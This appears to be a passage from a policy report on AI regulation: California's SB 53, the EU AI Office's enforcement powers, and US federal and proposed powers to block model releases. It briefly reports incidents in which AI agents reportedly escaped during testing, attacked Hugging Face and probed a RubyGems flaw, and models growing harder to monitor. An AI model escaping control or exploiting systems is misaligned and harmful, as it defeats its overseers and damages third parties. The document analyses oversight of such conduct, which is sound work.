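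Several people who worked on the report have a stake in this approach. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group that first proposed it to Newsom, and now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and the report itself discloses the moves.

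The argument is strongest for the published frameworks. Without OpenAI's document, the Midas Project could not have shown that the company had promised to assess loss of control in each new model but then published no such assessment. Legislators now know that a developer may keep two overlapping safety policies and follow the one it prefers. A later law could require a single policy with minimum contents.

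SB 53 is weaker on incident reporting. Legislators who want to prevent a disaster need to know about near misses, but the law mostly requires developers to report only after someone has died or been injured, or damage has exceeded $1 billion. If the first annual report shows no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether AI systems operated safely or caused damage below the threshold. A much lower threshold could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial reports, but the current one could be lowered considerably without doing so.

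SB 53 also provides too little support for the "verify" half of the approach. Ziosi and her co-authors write that such laws empower government bodies to check companies' claims. But in California, the office that receives the evidence cannot demand the test results behind a summary, and the attorney general had to rely on general law to demand them. Illinois's audits would come closer to verification, though only from 2028.

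### What critics say California gave up

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. In a follow-up, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that limited which employees the law protects.

The statute's text supports much of the complaint about whistleblowers. SB 53's special protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report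 legal violations. SB 53 prohibits so little that a dangerous practice may not be a violation, which could leave that engineer unprotected.

Employees who qualify get fairly strong rights. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

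SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators, who may be the people best able to understand a technical warning. Duball describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them said they had been the company's contact for two outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

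There was a good argument for passing SB 53 in 2025. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so a tougher law might not have been enacted at all. The weaker bill gave California a published framework for every large developer and gave New York and Illinois a basis to copy. But these are poor reasons for leaving the incident definition unchanged after July 2026, when even OpenAI wanted the legislature to broaden it.

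## The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, order them to change their conduct and fine them. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks these powers. The companies have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced any use of its stronger powers.

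### Who decides

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, in Springlex's copy of the Act, gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on these models, and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff can question companies and test models, but a decision to fine a developer or take its model off the market legally belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians.

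National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the law firm Orrick (2024) described general-purpose models as an important exception. A single enforcer has some advantages. EU data protection law depends on national regulators in 27 countries, and critics have accused some of them of lacking resources and applying the rules inconsistently, as noted in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

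### Information requests

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request information from a provider without evidence of a breach. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request, but it must give reasons.

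Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

With this power, officials in the inspector's case could have demanded the results of all 40 tests and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. But they would have needed to know what to ask for. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials search a developer's offices, though the Commission can search the offices of large online platforms under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

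### Evaluations and access

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can test a company's model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so when the company's written answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt a systemic-risk investigation, but the article's wording does not require an alert.

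The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can request access to a model's source code. The procedural rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list much more, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and "all levels of access granted to employees". Officials can also make the company switch off logs of what they do with the model, because a developer might otherwise see the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

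On paper, this is much better access than the British and American institutes get by agreement. A provider that refuses the Commission risks a fine at the Act's full rate.

### Corrective measures and commitments

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" measures from a provider. A provider that does not comply can be fined, so these requests are in effect corrective orders. The Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

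The compliance clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a developer assesses those risks badly, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model before it can request safeguards. The only stated condition for withdrawing the model altogether is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

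The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This may produce a safeguard sooner than a contested order would, and the provider avoids a finding that it broke the law. But the Commission may accept too little. Christoph argues that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office is unwilling to confront them. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments.

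Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This is the closest thing it has to a blocking power, and it might have been fast enough for the inspector's case. But Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim orders, and the Act authorised the Commission only to work out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that legislators never granted. Nobody has tested this argument, because the Commission has not announced any such order.

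### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same ceiling applies whether the provider broke the Act's substantive rules, ignored a request for information, answered it misleadingly, denied access to a model or failed to carry out a measure.

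Christoph's summary gives a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but the Act's text, as consolidated to July 2026, contains no such limit. A lower limit could make it cheaper for a company to refuse to answer than to reveal a serious breach. With a turnover of €20 billion, the company could be fined up to €600 million for the breach, but under the lower limit it would risk at most €200 million for refusing.

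These fines are large enough to deter the developer in the earlier example, which would have been deterred only by the prospect of a fine of nearly $40 million. The 3 per cent ceiling exceeds that amount for any company with revenue above about $1.3 billion. The Commission may impose much less than the maximum, however, and must take account of commitments the company has made.

Imposing a fine also takes time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the evidence in the file, with protections for other firms' secrets. It can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

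### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission's guidance page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission therefore did not present 2 August as a sharp break.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple" request without a penalty, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*,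 reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv learned from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's testing incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews reporting that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient. In late November, Uuk relayed a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

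On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
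|---|---|
| General information requests | Sent on 24 August to more than 30 companies |
| Requests about the summer incidents | Sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have replied |
| Evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Corrective measures, interim orders or binding commitments | None announced |
| Formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic | In preparation, according to Bloomberg, but not open |
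| Preliminary findings or fines | None announced |

Officials are asking the two companies questions, which is the only sense in which the EU "investigates" them, as some headlines say. The Commission needs formal proceedings to impose a fine but not to use its other powers, so it could already have asked to evaluate a model or requested new safeguards. If it judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and finds their formal answers insufficient too, it has a clear reason under Article 92 to test the models itself.

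### The incident OpenAI did not formally report

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* on 18 September that the company had not reported an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers, who had made the incident public, wrote that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

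The Act may not have required the missing report, although *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says it did. As Euractiv points out, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to be reportable, and OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could reduce the doubt by publishing examples of incidents it expects to be reported, including failed break-ins.

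### Whether the Act covers testing

The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act applies to models still in testing. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts testing before release, unless it is "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to describe a planned trial, so it may not cover an agent that escapes by accident.

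Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and it is a stretch to say that an agent's escape counts as the company putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

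The comparison supports giving someone the power to act, but it doesn't show that the AI Act does so. As the researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares, the Act is product legislation. Its central concepts are placing a model on the market and putting it into service, and neither depends on whom the model harms. If harm in Europe were enough for the Act to apply, the exemption for testing would cover only tests that caused no harm there.

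The Commission has a better argument in its statement to Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run. Under the recital on research, companies still have to comply when they later put a model on the market. If a developer sells a model in the EU after an escape, officials could ask whether the developer had properly assessed the risk of losing control. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

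This argument is weaker against a developer that never released the escaped model in the EU, which could say that it had never placed a regulated product on the market, however dangerous the model was. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find the exemption harder to use. OpenAI also has another possible defence, because the attack took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines.

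This uncertainty could weaken even the Commission's right to ask questions, because Article 91 covers only information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. A company that believed the Act did not apply could refuse to answer and let a court decide. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied, so the Commission has obtained information without having to prove its reading of the law. It will probably have to prove that reading if it tries to fine either company for what happened in testing.

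### Staff and companies' own definitions

Stan puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. That is about one employee for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question, some of which provide several models. According to Christoph, Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter for a Technology Stability Board, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That is more than four times as many, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

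The Office now also enforces some rules for AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for those inside very large online platforms. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise.

Outside experts can fill only part of the gap. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators can assess the most advanced models. The July rules may narrow the choice of experts further, because the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. The check is a sensible test of independence, but the people who know these models best have often worked with the companies that make them.

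More staff would not settle which standards to apply. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code requires them to assess risks and justify what they consider acceptable, but lets them set many of the definitions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

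That was a cautious choice, but another developer could make the opposite one. Suppose a model completes 10 of 40 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails the other 10. Its success rate is 75 per cent if refusals count as successes and 25 per cent if they do not. Two companies could truthfully report these different figures for identical behaviour.

Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that developers explain their choice at each one. Officials could then compare companies and challenge outliers. She considers a safety standard too ambitious while the technology changes so quickly, so her proposal would not set one. It would still improve on the present system, in which the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, as the open letter complained. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside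 the developers. These teams could check whether a reported figure was accurate, but they would still need to know which figure to ask for.

### Disclosure to officials only

Most of what companies tell the Office is confidential. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this arrangement "qualified transparency", an idea she traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Under this model, a trusted expert body gets full access to a system on the public's behalf and has a legal duty to keep the company's secrets. Söderlund argues that the body needs expertise, impartiality and the capacity to enforce the rules.

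The arrangement answers the trade-secret objection xAI raised in California, because EU law allows companies to disclose such secrets to authorities when legislation requires it. Officials can also read material that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact instructions that made a model help with sabotage.

Söderlund's article mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, rather than general-purpose models. She warns that the Act relies heavily on companies assessing their own high-risk systems, that national authorities may have too much to oversee, and that some systems are hard to understand even with full access. The AI Office has a similar problem with self-assessment. It formally meets her condition on enforcement, but its evaluation unit is probably still too small to meet her condition on expertise.

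Confidentiality also makes the Office harder to judge. If the Commission never opens proceedings, outsiders will not know whether OpenAI and Anthropic gave good answers, lawyers doubted the Act's reach, or nobody had time to read the replies. The Commission could publish the questions it asked, its reasons for closing a case and a summary of the evidence without revealing how a model works.

### What the Digital Services Act suggests

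The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act is the closest guide to how long an AI case might take. The Act's duties began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X (formerly Twitter) about four months later, on 18 December 2023. By that measure, the Commission's pace on AI in 2026 is not unusually slow.

Early information requests are a poor guide to what follows. In January 2024 the Commission sent requests about 17 platforms and search engines, including Amazon's store, YouTube and TikTok (Reuters, *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta*, 2024). It opened proceedings over only four of them that year. Christoph thinks the early cases mattered even without fines, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously.

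The first fine took much longer. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. If it opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027 and took as long, a fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be long out of date. The AI Office might be slower still because, as Christoph notes, the team behind the platform cases had more staff and years of experience in competition law.

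Commitments can work faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case over a TikTok feature that rewarded users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the feature. TikTok paused it within days, then promised to withdraw it permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. Article 93 allows a similar deal with an AI developer. But TikTok gave up one feature that it had just launched in France and Spain. A developer would have more to lose by accepting limits on how it tests its most advanced models.

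## Powers to stop a model's release

Congress has never passed a law designed to let the federal government block an AI model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days. Several bills would create an explicit power to block models. They differ mainly in who has to prove what, and in what happens to the model while officials decide.

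### Four ways to block a release

American drug law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, contains all four main designs, so it can illustrate how each one works.

| Design | Who has to make the case | If the authority does nothing | Example from US drug law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The company, which must show that the product is safe enough | The product stays off the market | A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it |
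| Waiting period after notice | The authority, which must find a reason to object in time | The company goes ahead when the period ends | A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the FDA objects |
| Emergency order | The authority, often on preliminary evidence, with a fuller hearing later | The product stays on sale | The health secretary can immediately suspend an approved drug that is an imminent hazard |
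| Court injunction | The authority, which must persuade a judge first | The product stays on sale | The government can ask a federal court to stop a company selling an unlawful drug |

Legislators can combine these designs, as drug law does. A company needs approval before it sells a drug, because a mistake could reach millions of patients, but it only has to wait a short time before starting a small trial with volunteers. The emergency power is for dangers that appear only after approval. In 1977 the health secretary used it against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid.

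### Lessons from drug approval

The United States used a waiting period for new drugs before it required approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given the drug to doctors for trials.

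Until October 1962, a drug could reach the market without the FDA's explicit approval, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. Congress then required companies to get that approval and to provide substantial evidence that a drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe.

But prior approval makes regulators more likely to keep a useful drug from people who need it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Innovation slowed in other countries too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Officials do have a reason to be too cautious, though, because people can identify the victims of a harmful drug but not the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

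More staff can reduce the delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

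The same trade-off applies to an AI model. A review is worth the delay if

q × d × H > B × T

where q is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the review finds it, H is the harm the flaw would cause, B is what society gains from each day of the model's use, and T is the length of the review in days. Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 1 per cent, d is 60 per cent and H is $5 billion. The review then prevents $30 million of expected harm, so a 60-day review is worthwhile if the model's benefits are below $500,000 a day. If reviewers don't know what to look for and d is only 10 per cent, the break-even point falls to about $83,000 a day.

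The most popular models are probably worth much more than $500,000 a day. A long review of those models is therefore justified only if the possible harm is far greater than $5 billion or the flaw is fairly likely. People who worry about AI-assisted biological weapons roughly believe that at least one of these conditions holds.

The FDA can rely on randomised trials with agreed measures of success, but AI evaluators have nothing as well established. However, a drug's main risk falls on patients who choose to take it for their own benefit. If someone used an AI model to sabotage a water plant, the people living nearby would not have chosen to use the model. This is a reason to accept a longer delay to a model's release than patients would accept for a drug.

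### Two state bans that legislators gave up

In 2024, California's SB 1047 came close to creating a power to block a model's release. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would not have needed approval to release a model. They would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could then have sued.

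Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. They dropped a proposed state agency that would have received developers' safety certifications. Partly at Anthropic's request, they also let the attorney general act only on violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" because small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That argument concerns the bill's scope, not the ban. SB 53, which he later signed, is also limited to the largest models but contains no ban.

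New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the original RAISE bill. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that deleted the ban and cut the penalties by 90 per cent.

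Either ban would have given an attorney general an argument in the inspector's case, since 12 failures in 40 tests looks like an unreasonable risk. But neither would have paused the release automatically. To stop it, the attorney general would have had to learn of the results and persuade a judge within three days. The bans that California and New York gave up were therefore a fairly weak means of prevention, though they would have let a court reject a developer's own standard as too lax.

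### The federal actions of June and July 2026

The federal government has since exercised much more power over releases than either state proposed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, describes a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the administration has not published. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

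The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House drafted an executive order that reportedly asked developers to share such models with the government for up to 90 days before release. President Trump had doubts about the order's effect on competition with China, and the White House pulled the draft on 21 May, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

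On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the order left "covered frontier models" undefined and made the process for testing cyber capabilities classified. The order also stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing.

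Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans (as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)).

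Journalists who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that he pointed to possible use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts could be right if he named a danger without giving evidence that these models posed it.

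Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). It criticises the government for acting after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the restriction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change of plan with the words "Bad news". Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the company restored access to them the next day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

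Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public. The Information reported in early November that they were still refusing to release information about it.

### Power without published reasons

Unlike the inspector, who had information but could not act on it, Lutnick could act without showing the public what he knew. His concern may well have been justified. Conner concedes in an earlier article, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without the evidence, though, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a sensible precaution or a punishment of Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company in court since February over the Defense Department's attempt to label it a "supply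 chain risk".

Published criteria would let a developer test its model before release and fix whatever the government considers unacceptable. They would also make unequal treatment easier to detect. For instance, if the threshold were a jailbreak that reliably produced working attacks on power grids, anyone with the right expertise could ask whether GPT-5.6 had the same fault.

A requirement to give reasons in individual cases would have made Lutnick explain why foreigners could not safely use the models on 12 June but could on 30 June. Perhaps Anthropic had repaired its safeguards, or perhaps officials had overestimated the danger. Either answer would be useful to the next developer. Officials could describe the kind of harm and the strength of the evidence while withholding the jailbreak itself, since publishing it would help attackers.

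An appeal would force the government to defend its reasons before someone who could reject them. An early Just Security analysis of the executive order predicted that courts would immediately thwart a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The administration instead relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the usual federal rules on court review. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, but Lutnick, not a judge, lifted the restrictions. OpenAI had even less to appeal against because the government had only made a request, though Altman probably knew what had happened to Anthropic.

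Legislative review is the weakest of the four safeguards in an emergency, but it can correct a pattern of decisions. Conner wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on models. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A rule that makes each order expire unless officials justify it again is easier to use, because Congress doesn't have to act.

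### The bills in Congress

After the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Two days before the order, the company had published a policy framework that compared AI testing to aircraft certification. The framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed testing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal from the previous week included an evaluator with no power to block deployments.

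In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. Its power to block a release was much narrower than that description suggests. The government would have to convince a court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, and a failed test would not be enough.

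The main rival is *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders without going to court first. The bill was still before a House committee in September.

| | Anthropic's leaked bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The commerce secretary |
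| What the danger must be | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same, and it can come from development or internal use as well as release |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The Commerce Department | The secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing |
| How closely judges check | They decide every question afresh | They ask only whether a final order was lawful and reasonable |
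| If the government does nothing | The model stays available | The model stays available, and any existing order lapses |
| Who assesses the models | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Licensed evaluators, for the largest developers |

The leaked bill would have been too slow for the inspector's case. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and by then the developer would have released the model. Officials would then have had to build their own case and wait for a judge. The FRONTIER Act also gives evaluators up to 72 hours, but the secretary could order the developer the same day to withdraw the model immediately.

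Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports other criticisms of the bill. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. Hashim does think the bill has better provisions than its rival on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

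A court-based process can be proposed in good faith. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, also has the government go through the courts to halt a system. Anthropic's version is a problem because it combines a court process with a very high threshold, no deference to anyone's technical judgement and no provision for a quick temporary order.

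Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, the company's chief executive then went further than the bill, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026). He thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

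Amodei also wants a compulsory wait, which he calls a speed limit, before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would set it at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. Unlike the waiting period in drug trials, the compulsory wait is mainly meant to slow development, whether or not anybody objects. Its advantage is that no official has to prove anything for the delay to happen. But if nobody examines the model during the wait, the developer will still put a dangerous one to work afterwards.

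### How the FRONTIER Act would have handled June

The FRONTIER Act has most of the safeguards that the June action lacked. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30 days. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would expire after 90 days unless new findings justified renewing it. Congressional committees would receive every order within three days.

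However, the secretary only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June restrictions did, might remain secret until the secretary lifted it, or permanently if it lapsed. Courts could not review it until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The sponsors could fix most of these problems by requiring a short public notice when each provisional order begins.

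The bill also has a clause that would make it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited ordinary foreign espionage could argue that the clause did not apply, and the June letter reportedly relied on similar grounds. To prevent this, Congress would also have to amend export-control law, perhaps by requiring reasons and court review whenever an order makes an AI model unavailable to the American public.

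### Objections to any blocking power

The most serious objection to these powers is that officials could misuse them for political ends, and events in June made that more plausible. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a choke point designed with good intentions would inevitably become a political tool for a later administration.

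Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the once-standard solution, an independent agency, no longer works because the Supreme Court decided in June that nearly every federal agency answers to the president. He proposes relying on private standards and outside auditors instead, as accounting does. But if an auditor finds that a developer has failed the standard, someone still needs the power to stop the release.

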